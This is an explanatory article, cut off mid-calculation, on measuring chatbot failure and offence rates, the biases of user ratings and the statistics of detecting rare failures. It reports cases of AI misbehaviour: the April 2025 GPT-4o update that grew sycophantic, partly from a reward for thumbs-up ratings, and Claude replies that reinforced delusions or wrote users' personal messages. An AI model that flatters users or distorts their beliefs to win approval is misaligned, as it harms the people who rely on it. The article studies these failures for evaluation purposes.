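# Why evaluating open-ended chatbots is hard: user ratings, offence rates and rare failures at scale

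## What a chatbot's failure rate is and how deployers measure it

A chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers people's messages in ordinary language. Its failure rate is the share of replies that break a stated rule, such as one against being offensive or helping people injure themselves. The failure rate for offensive replies is called the offence rate. Deployers, the companies that release chatbots, use these rates to judge whether a new version is fit to release and whether the current one is getting worse.

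The basic unit is the turn, meaning one user message and the chatbot's reply. A released chatbot's conversations with real users are its production traffic. Most turns go well, so failure rates tend to be tiny fractions, but even a tiny rate can mean many failures across the traffic of a popular service.

### Conversation has no answer key

Researchers often test language models with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. That works for arithmetic, but few of the messages people send to chatbots resemble exam questions. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used language models to classify about 1.1 million messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025. About 49% asked for information or advice, 40% asked the chatbot to produce something, and 11% only expressed a thought or feeling. Thousands of different cover letters could be acceptable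 for the same job, and it is hard to define a correct reply to a message that asks for nothing.

A chatbot can also reply differently to the same message on different runs. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a request for five projects for "ECE", which can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. ChatGPT sometimes suggested teaching projects and sometimes engineering ones, and how often it suggested each depended on the user's stored name. The difference between names disappeared when "5" in the request was changed to "some". An evaluator therefore has to judge a distribution of replies, because one good reply to a prompt is only weak evidence that the next reply to it will be good.

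The user also affects how a conversation develops. If a new model gives a different first reply, the user might have written a different second message, so a stored conversation can only test the next reply to a fixed history, not the whole exchange.

Quality and safety also need separate judgements, because a fluent, accurate reply can still demean someone. Eloundou and colleagues compared ChatGPT's replies to users with typically male and typically female names and found no statistically significant difference in accuracy or clarity, but they did find harmful gender stereotypes in a small fraction of such comparisons. A reply can also be safe but useless, as in over-refusal, where the chatbot declines or hedges a harmless request.

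### Four instruments

**User ratings** are the easiest evidence to collect. Many chatbots have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and a deployer can also infer satisfaction from what the user writes next. Chatterji and colleagues inferred it with an automated classifier that labelled interactions good, bad or unknown. Good ones were about three times as common as bad ones in late 2024 and more than four times as common by July 2025. These figures come from real use, but they measure whether the user seemed pleased, so a racist joke could count as a good interaction if the user asked for it.

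**Tests before release** put a candidate model through prompts that evaluators have written, generated or picked out of old conversations. A challenging-prompt test uses prompts chosen because they tend to make models fail. In red-teaming, people or programs try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) says deployers have used these tests for two purposes, to stress-test a model in situations that almost never arise and to estimate how often it will misbehave in ordinary use. The tests suit the first purpose much better. On OpenAI's challenging prompts about hate, GPT-5.4 gave unsafe replies 5.7% of the time. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives the rate in production traffic as 39.0 per 100,000 turns, or 0.039%, which is roughly 146 times lower. The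 ratio between the two rates also varies by type of failure. For extremism, the test recorded no failures, while production traffic had 4.6 per 100,000 turns.

**Labelled samples of production traffic** come closest to measuring a failure rate directly. The deployer samples random turns from real conversations, and a grader, now usually a language model rather than a person, marks each reply as acceptable or failing. Williams and colleagues sampled about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations from two weeks in March 2026 and used another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, as the grader. Besides the figure for hate, they found 63.4 harassing replies per 100,000 turns and 3.7 that gave unsafe assistance with self-harm or suicide.

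Even a sample of that size covers only part of the service. The researchers excluded users who do not allow OpenAI to use their data for model improvement, along with temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software and any conversation with a file attached. People may behave differently in a temporary chat than in one the service keeps. Outsiders mostly cannot check, because real conversations are private and labs usually cannot share them, as OpenAI acknowledges on its alignment blog.

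**Complaints and public incidents** are the oldest source of evidence about failures. They include user reports, widely shared screenshots, newspaper stories and lawsuits. They can reveal a kind of failure for which nobody had written a category, and they sometimes document the harm that followed, which a label on a reply never does. But the number of complaints has no known relation to the total number of failures. Ten complaints might reflect ten failures, or ten thousand that mostly went unreported. A jump in complaints might come from a worse model, more users or recent news coverage. Complaints can alert a deployer to a problem, but the deployer needs one of the other methods to estimate a failure rate.

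### What goes on top and what goes underneath

Every failure rate is a fraction. The numerator is the number of failures, which depends on what the deployer has decided to count. In the OpenAI data, "hate" covers abusive, demeaning or violent content aimed at protected classes, and "harassment" covers abuse of people or groups outside that category. An offence rate limited to hate would be 39.0 per 100,000 turns. One that took in both would be 102.4, or about 1 turn in 1,000. Neither definition depends on whether the user minded, so a hateful limerick written to order counts as a failure even if the person who ordered it laughed. (People also disagree about which replies fit a definition, which is a large problem of its own.)

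The numerator also depends on the model version and the date. Williams and colleagues measured hateful replies at 11.4 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5, 38.0 for GPT-5.1, 17.8 for GPT-5.2 and 39.0 for GPT-5.4. "ChatGPT's offence rate" is therefore ambiguous without a version and a date.

The denominator of a failure rate is usually the number of turns, conversations or users, and mixing these up can change the result severalfold. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations, of which 900 last 2 turns and 100 last 32 turns, and it fails in 1% of turns in the long conversations but never in the short ones. That makes 32 failures in 5,000 turns, or 0.64%. An analyst who instead picks conversations at random, and then one random turn from each, will find a failure only 0.1% of the time, because long conversations now carry no more weight than short ones. Both sampling methods are valid, but they estimate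 different quantities.

Narrowing the denominator to one kind of task can matter just as much. Eloundou and colleagues compared pairs of replies to the same prompt under two different names. They found harmful stereotypes in fewer than 0.1% of pairs across random English prompts, but among requests to write a story, the rate for one older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was above 2%. Someone who used that model mainly for fiction would have learned very little from the overall figure.

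Some harms build up over many conversations, so a per-turn failure rate can miss them. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a student who talks to a chatbot companion every day for months. Each reply passes the usual safety checks, but the student's decisions and emotional dependence change in worrying ways. The per-turn failure rate could be zero throughout. An evaluator would have to follow users over time to detect the harm, but most safety evaluations look at single replies to prompts that researchers selected.

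### From turns to users

A per-turn rate does not by itself tell a deployer how many people meet a failure. Take an invented chatbot that fails in 1 of every 10,000 turns, with users who each have 50 turns a week. If failures strike independently, the chance that a given user meets at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ = 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005,

where p is the failure rate per turn and n is the number of turns. So about 0.5% of users, or 1 in 200, meet a failure in any one week. Over a year the same user has 2,600 turns and the chance rises to about 23%.

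The assumption that failures are independent is probably false for many kinds of failure. A person who wants abusive text will ask for it again, and a model's bad replies stay in the conversation, where they can influence its later ones. When failures cluster like this, it is more useful to calculate the share of users affected as the average number of failures per user divided by the average number per *affected* user. The average user in the example meets 0.005 failures a week. If affected users meet an average of ten a week, the share affected is 0.05%, or 1 in 2,000.

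Now give the chatbot 20 million such users, who together have a billion turns a week. At 1 in 10,000 that makes 100,000 failures. If they are independent, nearly 100,000 people see one each; if they cluster in tens, 10,000 people see ten each. The per-turn rate is identical. For a stray insult the first pattern may be worse, since more people receive one. For bad replies to people in a mental health crisis the second looks much more dangerous, and a deployer who tracked only turns could not tell which pattern it had. (Nor could it establish a rate this low from a small sample.)

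A billion turns is a realistic number for a large chatbot. Chatterji and colleagues counted an average of 2.6 billion user messages a day on ChatGPT's consumer plans in late June 2025, or a billion about every nine hours. By July, about 700 million weekly users were sending 18 billion messages a week, roughly 26 each. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reported that the company had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, but it didn't include a message count. If the average had stayed at 26, those users would have sent about 31 billion messages a week, and the invented failure rate would have produced about 3 million failures.

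The average may well have risen. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50% more messages per day six months after signing up than at the start. Heavier use raises the per-user failure rate even if the chatbot has not changed. If someone goes from 50 turns a week to 75, their weekly chance of a failure rises from 0.5% to about 0.75%.

Chatterji and colleagues explain that ChatGPT's user totals count login credentials and, for people who have not logged in, browser cookies, so one person with two accounts, or with a phone and a laptop, can count twice. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* notes that there is no reliable public estimate of how many distinct people the 1.2 billion users represent. When a person's turns are split between two accounts, the share of accounts with a failure will be lower than the share of people who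 see one.

### What the model writes and what the user sees

A deployer can put filters around a model. These are separate programs that check the user's message before the model answers, or the reply before the user sees it, and block or replace whatever they flag. The chatbot then has two failure rates. The model-level rate is how often the model writes a bad reply, and the user-visible rate is how often a bad reply gets through to the user.

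Suppose the invented chatbot gets a filter with a recall of 80%, meaning that it catches 80% of real failures. Of the 100,000 bad replies in a billion turns, 20,000 now reach users, so the user-visible offence rate falls from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. But if the filter also wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 acceptable replies, it removes about a million of them. Users experience this as over-refusal, even though the filter blocked the replies and not the chatbot. The offence rate does not include these wrongly blocked replies.

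The model-level rate is the better one for comparing models, and it shows what would happen if the filter broke or another company built a product on the model without it. The visible rate is closer to what the public experiences. User ratings and complaints mostly reflect visible replies, whereas a test run on the bare model before release measures the model-level rate. A labelled sample could measure either, depending on whether the log keeps replies from before or after filtering. Williams and colleagues do not state whether filters stopped any of the replies they labelled, so their figure of 39 hateful replies per 100,000 turns is safest to read as an upper limit on what users in that sample saw, provided the grader labelled the replies correctly.

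## What user ratings tell a deployer, and what they miss

A bad reply that gets past a deployer's filters produces a bad rating only if the user reads it, objects to it, notices the rating button and bothers to press it. Most users don't do all of this, and those who do are not a random sample.

### How a reaction becomes a number

Two older systems collected user ratings in very different ways. In the Alexa Prize, a competition Amazon launched in 2016, university teams built "socialbots", chatbots that make conversation through the Alexa voice assistant. According to *Conversational AI* (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, 2018), a user said "Alexa, let's chat", and a randomly chosen bot answered without revealing which team had built it. Afterwards Alexa asked how the user felt about speaking with this socialbot again, and the user answered with one to five stars. BlenderBot 3, which Meta put on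 a public website for American adults in August 2022, had a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down on every message. According to *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022), a thumbs-down opened a menu of reasons: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or other.

Alexa users gave one star rating to a whole conversation, which averaged 12 turns. A user who got eleven pleasant replies and one insult had to rate them all with a single number, based on whether they would come back rather than whether anything had gone wrong. When users can give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to a single message, the deployer can see which reply they were rating. But unless users can also choose a reason from a menu, the deployer can't tell whether a thumbs-down was for a slur or a wrong date.

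The deployer then summarises the ratings, usually as a mean number of stars or as a positivity rate, the share of all thumbs that are thumbs-up. The deployer can use either figure to decide an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get a new version and the rest keep the old one. Developers can also use ratings in training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, one or more reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Nobody has rated the replies a model writes during training, so developers often use past ratings to build a reward model, a program that predicts how people would rate a reply. Any bias in the ratings then affects what the chatbot writes to everyone, including people who never rated anything.

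### The people who don't rate

The bias from missing ratings is easy to write down. Suppose a fraction q of replies are offensive. Users rate an offensive reply with probability a and any other reply with probability b. To keep things simple, assume that everyone who rates an offensive reply flags it as offensive and that nobody flags a harmless one. The share of ratings that report offence is then

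q·a / (q·a + (1 − q)·b).

If a and b are equal, this equals q, and the ratings give the right answer. If they differ and q is small, the answer is off by a factor of about a/b.

Suppose a chatbot produces a million replies, 1,000 of them offensive, and users rate 4% of the ordinary ones, giving 39,960 ratings. If offended users are angry enough to rate 20% of the time, they add 200 flags. About 0.5% of all ratings are then offence flags, five times the true rate of 0.1%. If offended users of the same chatbot mostly just close the app and rate only 1% of the time, they add 10 flags, and about 0.025% of ratings are offence flags, a quarter of the true rate.

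Dividing the flags by all turns, rated or not, gives estimates that are far too low, 0.02% in the first case and 0.001% in the second. Collecting more ratings doesn't remove the bias, which would be the same with ten million ratings as with forty thousand. The deployer needs to know a/b, and can only find it by having someone label a random sample of all replies, including those nobody rated.

The direction of the bias is hard to predict. A user insulted by a chatbot has more reason than most to complain, but one who asked for the offensive reply has no reason to, and one in distress may not think to give feedback. The two probabilities can also change over time. If the deployer makes the feedback button bigger, the measured rate may change even though the replies have not.

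Randomising an A/B test solves only part of this. It makes the two groups of users alike, but the people who choose to rate can still differ between them. Suppose the old and new versions each please users in 80% of turns, and everyone with the old version rates 4% of the time. The new version is more charming, so pleased users rate 6% of the time, while displeased users still rate 4% of the time. The share of positive ratings rises from 80% to almost 86%, even though the new version pleases users no more often than the old one.

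### Stars in the Alexa Prize

Amazon's competition was an early large test of ratings from real users. In *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) report hundreds of thousands of ratings from the first year, with a mean of 3 stars and a standard deviation of 1.5. That spread is very wide for a five-point scale, since the largest possible standard deviation is 2, which occurs when half the users give one star and half give five.

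The mean also depended on who was rating. Users who had talked to the same bot at least twice gave 2.8 on average. Amazon also recruited more than 2,000 Alexa users to score their conversations for how engaging they were, and these people gave 2.4. The gap between 3 and 2.4 is larger than the improvement that all the teams together achieved before the finals, when the average rose from 2.76 to 3.16. (The recruits were also answering a somewhat different question, so some of the gap may come from that.)

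Other differences between raters had nothing to do with the bots. *Building A User-Centric and Content-Driven Socialbot*, a 2020 review of the competition's evaluation methods, cites one team's finding that users in a great mood gave about 1.4 stars more than unhappy ones. Users who swore more gave lower ratings. This is worrying for a deployer that cares about offence, because people who swear at a chatbot are probably not typical of the people it might offend.

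Shalyminov, Dušek and Lemon (2018), who worked on one of the 2017 finalists, report in *Neural Response Ranking for Social Conversation* that users rated fewer than half of conversations. They also compared the star ratings with what users said aloud during the chat, such as "that was interesting". A conversation's rating had a correlation of 0.11 with its number of positive remarks and 0.04 with its number of negative remarks. If unhappy users gave fewer stars, we would expect the second correlation to be clearly negative. Longer conversations contain more remarks of both kinds, which complicates the comparison, but the ratings still had very little to do with the complaints.

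*Beyond User Self-Reported Likert Scale Ratings* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020) examined 3,608 ten-turn conversations about films with the bot that won in 2018. Users had given 44% of them five stars, but when an expert read 50 of these five-star conversations, the expert gave 27 of them four stars or fewer. Experts then read pairs of conversations and judged which one would leave a user more likely to come back. They disagreed with the users' stars in about a third of pairs. They disagreed 45% of the time when the ratings were one star apart, close to the 50% expected by chance, and 16% of the time when one conversation had five stars and the other had one.

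Star ratings are still useful for comparing bots, because random noise in the average shrinks as ratings accumulate. With 100,000 ratings and a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, the standard error of the mean is only about 0.005 stars. Liang and colleagues accept that many noisy ratings can show which of two systems is better, but they object that the ratings can't reliably identify the bad conversations, which a deployer needs to find when looking for offensive replies.

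Comparing one year with another is harder, because users' expectations change. Ratings in 2018 were about 10% higher than in 2017, but users might have become easier or harder to please. *Advancing the State of the Art in Open Domain Dialog Systems* (2018) describes how Amazon therefore sent a small share of its 2018 users to the previous year's winner, with its data refreshed. All the 2018 finalists scored higher than the old winner, the best by more than 5%. Keeping an old version running as a control is a good way to account for changing expectations, but it doesn't correct for the missing ratings of people who never rate.

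To catch offensive replies, Amazon ran a monitor separate from the star ratings, at first based on a list of banned words. When a bot said something profane or offensive, Amazon took it offline for at least six hours. Ram and colleagues write that such incidents were infrequent, but they give no rate, and a word list would have missed insults made of ordinary words.

### BlenderBot 3 and the flags nobody sent

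BlenderBot 3 provides better evidence about offence because its users could give a reason and Meta later paid people to check. Shuster and colleagues published early figures for two versions of the model. Users liked 4% of the large model's messages and flagged 1.15% as off topic, 1.10% as nonsensical or incorrect, and 0.16% as rude or inappropriate. They flagged 0.04% of a much smaller model's messages as rude or inappropriate. The two rudeness rates amount to about 15 messages out of 9,197 and 6 out of 15,088, and Meta collected them at different times, so they don't establish that the large model is four times ruder.

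Crowdworkers, people paid to do small tasks online, then checked a sample of ratings for the smaller model. They agreed with 70% of the users' likes and 79% of the dislikes. This difference may come from the scoring rule rather than from dislikes being more trustworthy. Three crowdworkers read each message, and the researchers counted it as disliked if any of them disliked it, which made it easier to agree with a dislike than with a like.

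The follow-up, *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), used a majority vote, and the order reversed. It analysed about 2.8 million BlenderBot messages from roughly the first three months. Crowdworkers judged 90% of the liked messages good, but also 46% of those that users had flagged as inappropriate. The two checks used different messages, so the voting rule may not explain the whole change, but an agreement figure is hard to interpret unless the rule is also given.

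Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers label messages whether or not users had rated them, which makes it possible to see what the users missed. Although 31% of users gave some feedback, about 95% of messages received none. The researchers classed a conversation as adversarial if an automatic safety classifier had flagged more than 5% of its messages, and as standard otherwise.

| Conversations | Bot messages users flagged as inappropriate | Bot messages crowdworkers judged inappropriate |
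|---|---|---|
| All | 0.10% | 1.1% |
| Standard | 0.099% | 0.59% |
| Adversarial | 0.104% | 2.4% |

Overall, the users' figure is about an eleventh of the crowdworkers'. Users missed even more than this suggests, because crowdworkers thought many of the flagged messages were fine. Users flagged 2,272 messages as inappropriate, and crowdworkers judged about 1,230 of these bad for any reason. If 1.1% of all the bot's messages were inappropriate, there were about 30,000 inappropriate messages. So users flagged at most about 4% of the messages that were inappropriate by the crowdworkers' standard.

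The difference between the last two rows matters even more, because the crowdworkers found four times as many inappropriate messages in adversarial conversations as in standard ones, while the users' flags hardly changed. Anyone watching only the flags would have concluded that the bot behaved equally well with both groups. People who goad a chatbot into saying something nasty probably don't then report it. In the formula, a was much lower in the conversations where q was highest.

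The apparent offence rate depends on the denominator. Flags for inappropriate messages made up a little over 2% of all ratings, about twice the crowdworkers' rate, but only 0.10% of all messages. A deployer could have reported either figure as its offence rate, though the first is too high and the second far too low.

Some users deliberately give false feedback. Meta's researchers called them "trolls", and Shuster and colleagues summarise an experiment that tested their effect on a safety classifier trained on labels from simulated users. The classifier's error rate was 4% when all the users were honest, and 31% when half were trolls and the training took no precautions. The best defence reduced it to 12% by scoring the trustworthiness of each user as well as each label, on the reasoning that someone who sends one false label will probably send more.

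Filtering out unreliable raters made much less difference on the real BlenderBot data. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and removing users whose labels looked unreliable raised its accuracy from 80.7% to 82.0%. They also found that much of the feedback in adversarial conversations seemed sincere. A person can be rude to a chatbot and still rate its replies honestly, so removing everyone who swears would lose useful ratings. Users who gave no ratings were probably a bigger problem on that website than users who gave deliberately false ones.

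### What ratings are good for

The same data also support keeping the buttons. Crowdworkers judged, by majority vote, that about half the messages BlenderBot's users disliked were bad, roughly three times the rate for unrated messages (about 17%). Likes were less informative, since 90% of liked messages were good, compared with 82.5% of unrated ones. A deployer with limited time to read conversations should start with the disliked messages.

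OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) goes further, stating that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is a little stronger than the BlenderBot figures support, though the crowdworkers were not necessarily right when they disagreed with users. Users know what they meant by the question and may know that the answer was false or that a recipe didn't work, which a crowdworker reading the exchange later often can't tell.

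Ratings are also cheap, and they come from real use of the chatbot. Xu and colleagues had about 94,000 thumbs ratings from BlenderBot's users without paying for them. They tried several ways of training a small version of the model on its public conversations and scored the results with an automatic judge. The judge classed 83.3% of the original model's replies as good. Training directly on the users' ratings raised this to only 85.1%, because so few messages had one. Using the ratings to build a reward model, which could then label every message, raised it to 89.5%. Adding crowdworkers' labels and safety data to the reward model raised it only to 90.4%. These scores are somewhat circular, since the judge was itself one of the reward models, but the free ratings seem to have provided most of the gain.

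A paid label was still more useful than a user's thumbs rating. A reward model trained on about 23,000 crowdworker labels predicted held-out human judgements with 88.8% accuracy, compared with 80.7% for a model trained on four times as many thumbs ratings.

So ratings do well on common faults, where the deployer wants to know which of two versions people like more, or wants examples to read. They do badly as a measure of how often a chatbot offends people. (A mean rating would hardly move for a rare failure even if every user rated every reply honestly.)

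### Choosing between two replies

Asking raters to compare replies is one way around their different standards. A generous rater may give a reply five stars and a harsh rater may give it three, yet both may agree about which of two replies is better. The two experts who compared conversations for Liang and colleagues agreed well, with a kappa of 0.83 (kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement).

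Preference leaderboards do this on a large scale with ordinary users. On a site such as Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, a visitor types a message, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. The usual way to turn votes into a ranking is to give each model a score s, chosen so that the chance of model A beating model B is as close as possible to

1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

Two models with equal scores each win half the time, and a model that leads by 1 point wins about 73% of the time. Liang and colleagues used the same formula in a program that predicts which of two conversations is better.

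The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding 10 points to every model would leave every prediction unchanged. A score therefore has no zero point and can't be converted into a failure rate. If every model on a leaderboard became twice as offensive, the ranking could stay the same. When both replies to a message are offensive, one of them still wins the vote unless the site lets voters reject both.

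Voting also leaves two of the older problems unsolved. People choose whether to visit a leaderboard and vote, and what they type there may differ from what they type to a chatbot they use for work or comfort. They also vote within moments of reading a reply, before they can find out whether its advice was any good. Flattering replies have an advantage in these comparisons, as they do with a thumbs-up button. OpenAI uses both side-by-side preferences and thumbs ratings in its A/B tests, and neither stopped a bad release in April 2025.

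### GPT-4o, April 2025

GPT-4o was then the main model behind ChatGPT, and OpenAI had released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness since May 2024. The next update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of past conversations and fresher data. One change added a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

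The combined model was sycophantic: its replies were aimed at pleasing users at the expense of honesty or the users' interests. Flattery was the most obvious part, but OpenAI writes that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, and that this raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the sycophancy before release. Its offline evaluations, run on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, though some were more worried about changes in tone and style. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but nobody had told the testers to look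 for it, and none of the tests required before deployment covered it.

OpenAI chose to release the model because its numbers were good, despite a few people's unease. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that the model was not behaving as it should. Late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation) to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the episode.

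OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift because it sometimes favours agreeable replies. This is plausible, but OpenAI didn't publish any figures from the A/B test or an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal and retrained the model, so we can't tell how much that signal contributed. Memory may have contributed too, since OpenAI had seen it worsen sycophancy in some cases.

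The A/B test failed to catch the sycophancy because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn thumbs-ups, then used thumbs-ups as part of the evidence that the training had worked. A model that has learned to please raters will usually do well on a test that measures whether raters are pleased. The test was close to worthless for detecting sycophancy, though it could have caught many other problems, such as the model becoming rude or slow.

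OpenAI promised a number of changes:

- It would treat problems such as hallucination, deception, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good.
- It would add tests for sycophancy to the deployment process, and improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests more generally.
- It would give more weight to hands-on testing, and might let volunteers try some models in an "alpha" phase before release.
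- It would change how it collects and uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction counts heavily.
- It would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations.

OpenAI's commitment to overrule a favourable A/B test most directly addresses the decision it got wrong. Its testers had warned it correctly, but it had no rule for what to do when such a warning conflicted with the ratings. Long-term satisfaction would be a better target than a quick thumbs-up, but it is much harder to measure, and users who are pleased for months could still be worse off.

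User feedback was also among the signals OpenAI was watching when it decided to withdraw the model, though the company didn't specify which kind of feedback was decisive. A written complaint that a chatbot has started flattering users contains information that a positivity rate doesn't.

### When users like what may harm them

A single bad update might have been an accident of one training run. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same conflict in a year of ordinary ratings of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. It studied what it calls disempowerment, which happens when a conversation leaves someone with false beliefs or with moral judgements that are not really their own, or leads them to act against their values. A transcript seldom shows whether this happened, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for it. In severe cases Claude confirmed a user's belief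 that intelligence agencies were stalking them, or wrote every message that a user sent to a romantic partner.

The researchers took more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down, and had another Claude model grade each one for disempowerment potential. Users rated conversations with moderate or severe potential positively more often than average. This was true for all three kinds of harm: distorted beliefs, distorted moral judgements and distorted actions.

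The pattern changed when the conversation showed signs that the harm had actually occurred. For distorted moral judgements and actions, positivity fell well below average. Some of these users had sent a message Claude wrote, then come back to say they regretted it. The grading method explains part of this drop, because the graders looked for expressions of regret, and people who express regret will naturally give worse ratings. For distorted beliefs, positivity stayed above average. Someone who has come to believe in a conspiracy with a chatbot's help has no reason to rate the chatbot badly, because they think it told them the truth.

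Anthropic acknowledges in its summary of the study that users who rate conversations may not be typical, and that they tend to rate conversations that were especially good or bad. The researchers applied each thumbs-up or thumbs-down to the whole conversation, so they can't tell whether users liked the worrying part or something else. They also don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful reply. People who confide in Claude about their troubles might rate it highly whatever it writes. The researchers did find the same pattern across different subjects, so the mix of topics is less likely to explain it.

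Non-response may also have changed a trend in the study. The share of rated conversations with disempowerment potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025. Claude might have become worse, or users might have become more willing to confide in it. But as models improve, users also have fewer simple mistakes to complain about. Conversations with disempowerment potential would then make up a growing share of the rated ones even if they were no more common overall, and the researchers could not rule this out.

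A bias in raw user ratings matters for training only if it survives the steps between collecting the ratings and finishing the model. Sharma and colleagues tested one such step. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out disempowering replies, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons between replies) to pick the best answer. This preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting the top-scoring answer from larger sets barely changed the share of disempowering replies. The preference model therefore didn't reproduce users' apparent preference for such replies, but it didn't correct for it either, at least on these artificial prompts chosen to be difficult. A developer that wants fewer of these replies would have to reward their absence directly, using some judgement other than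 whether the user was pleased.

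## Why averages and small tests cannot show rare failures

Even if every user gave honest ratings, the average would detect rare failures poorly, because a few terrible replies barely change an average over many thousands of good ones.

### How an average dilutes a failure

Let p be the failure rate per turn and D the number of rating points that a failure costs. If ordinary replies average m points, the mean over all replies is

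(1 − p)·m + p·(m − D) = m − pD.

Failures therefore lower the mean rating by only pD, the failure rate times the points lost per failure. Suppose each failure lowers a rating by 3 points on a five-point scale, and a new version raises the failure rate from 1 to 2 in 10,000. The mean falls by 0.0001 × 3 = 0.0003 points, for example from 4.2 to 4.1997. If the chatbot has a billion turns a week, the new version produces 100,000 extra failures a week.

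A small improvement elsewhere can cancel the drop in the mean rating. If the new version also earns one extra point on 3 of every 10,000 replies, perhaps because it formats tables better, the mean stays the same, and averaging more ratings won't reveal the extra failures.

Even without such a coincidence, the deployer has to distinguish a drop of 0.0003 points in the mean rating from chance variation. In this example, the standard deviation of individual ratings, σ, is 1.2 points. If an A/B test collects n ratings in each arm (the group of users who get one version), the difference between the two means has a standard error of √(2σ²/n), which is roughly the size of difference that chance alone would typically produce.

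People who plan such tests usually set two targets. If the versions are equally good, the test should wrongly report a difference only 5% of the time (the significance level). If there is a real difference of size δ, the test should detect it 80% of the time (the power). To meet the first target, the deployer ignores any difference smaller than 1.96 standard errors. To meet the second as well, δ has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting δ = 2.80 × √(2σ²/n) and solving for n gives

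n = 2σ² × 2.80² / δ² ≈ 16σ² / δ².

*All about Sample-Size Calculations for A/B Testing* (Zhou, Lu and Shallah, 2023) describes the shorter version as a common rule of thumb. With σ = 1.2 and δ = 0.0003, the deployer needs about 250 million ratings per arm.

If users rate only 4% of turns, collecting that many ratings takes 6.3 billion turns per arm, or nearly 13 billion in total. ChatGPT, which handled 2.6 billion consumer messages a day in June 2025, would have needed all of that traffic for almost five days. A chatbot with a million turns a day would need 34 years.

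The formula also gives the smallest change that a given test can reliably detect. With a million ratings per arm, that is a drop of about 0.005 points. The failure rate would have to rise from 1 to about 17 in 10,000 for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

### Counting failures directly

The deployer can do far better by having a grader label each reply as acceptable or failing, and then comparing the two failure rates. A yes-or-no outcome with probability p has variance p(1 − p), so the sample-size formula becomes

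n = 2·p̄(1 − p̄) × 2.80² / δ²,

where p̄ is the average of the two rates. Here p̄ is 0.00015 and δ is 0.0001, which gives about 235,000 replies per arm. That is roughly a thousandth of the number of ratings.

Counting offensive replies takes much less data than averaging ratings because it removes most of the noise. Users disagree about whether an ordinary reply deserves four stars or five, and those disagreements hide the effect of a few failures on the average. A grader who only judges whether a reply is offensive gives all the ordinary replies the same label.

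The advantage of labels over ratings grows as failures get rarer. To detect a doubling from p to 2p, a deployer needs about 23.5/p labelled replies per arm, or about 16σ²/(p²D²) ratings. If the failure is ten times rarer, the deployer needs ten times as many labels but a hundred times as many ratings. The 4% rating rate also doesn't limit labelling, since a grader can label replies that no user rated.

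Most pre-release tests use far fewer than 235,000 replies. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) gives an example in which detecting a 3-percentage-point difference between two models takes 969 questions, and suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000. That size is sensible for comparing scores on a maths test, but 3 percentage points is 300 replies in every 10,000, far more than a rare failure would affect.

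In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculated the statistical power of eight published test suites of 250 to 2,100 prompts each. Distinguishing a model that fails 1% of the time from one that fails 0.5% of the time takes about 4,670 prompts per model. None of the eight suites had 80% power to do this. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, had 23%.

Miller recommends running two models on the same questions and analysing the difference in their scores on each question. If the models tend to do badly on the same questions, much of the noise cancels out. In Miller's example, where the scores have a correlation of 0.5, this reduces the variance by a third. With rare failures, the method helps only if both models tend to fail on the same prompts. It can't be used in an ordinary A/B test, because the two groups of users write different messages.

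### When a test finds no failures

A clean result on a small test is easy to over-interpret. If each reply fails independently with probability p, the chance that n replies all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% upper bound on the failure rate, we look for the value of p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

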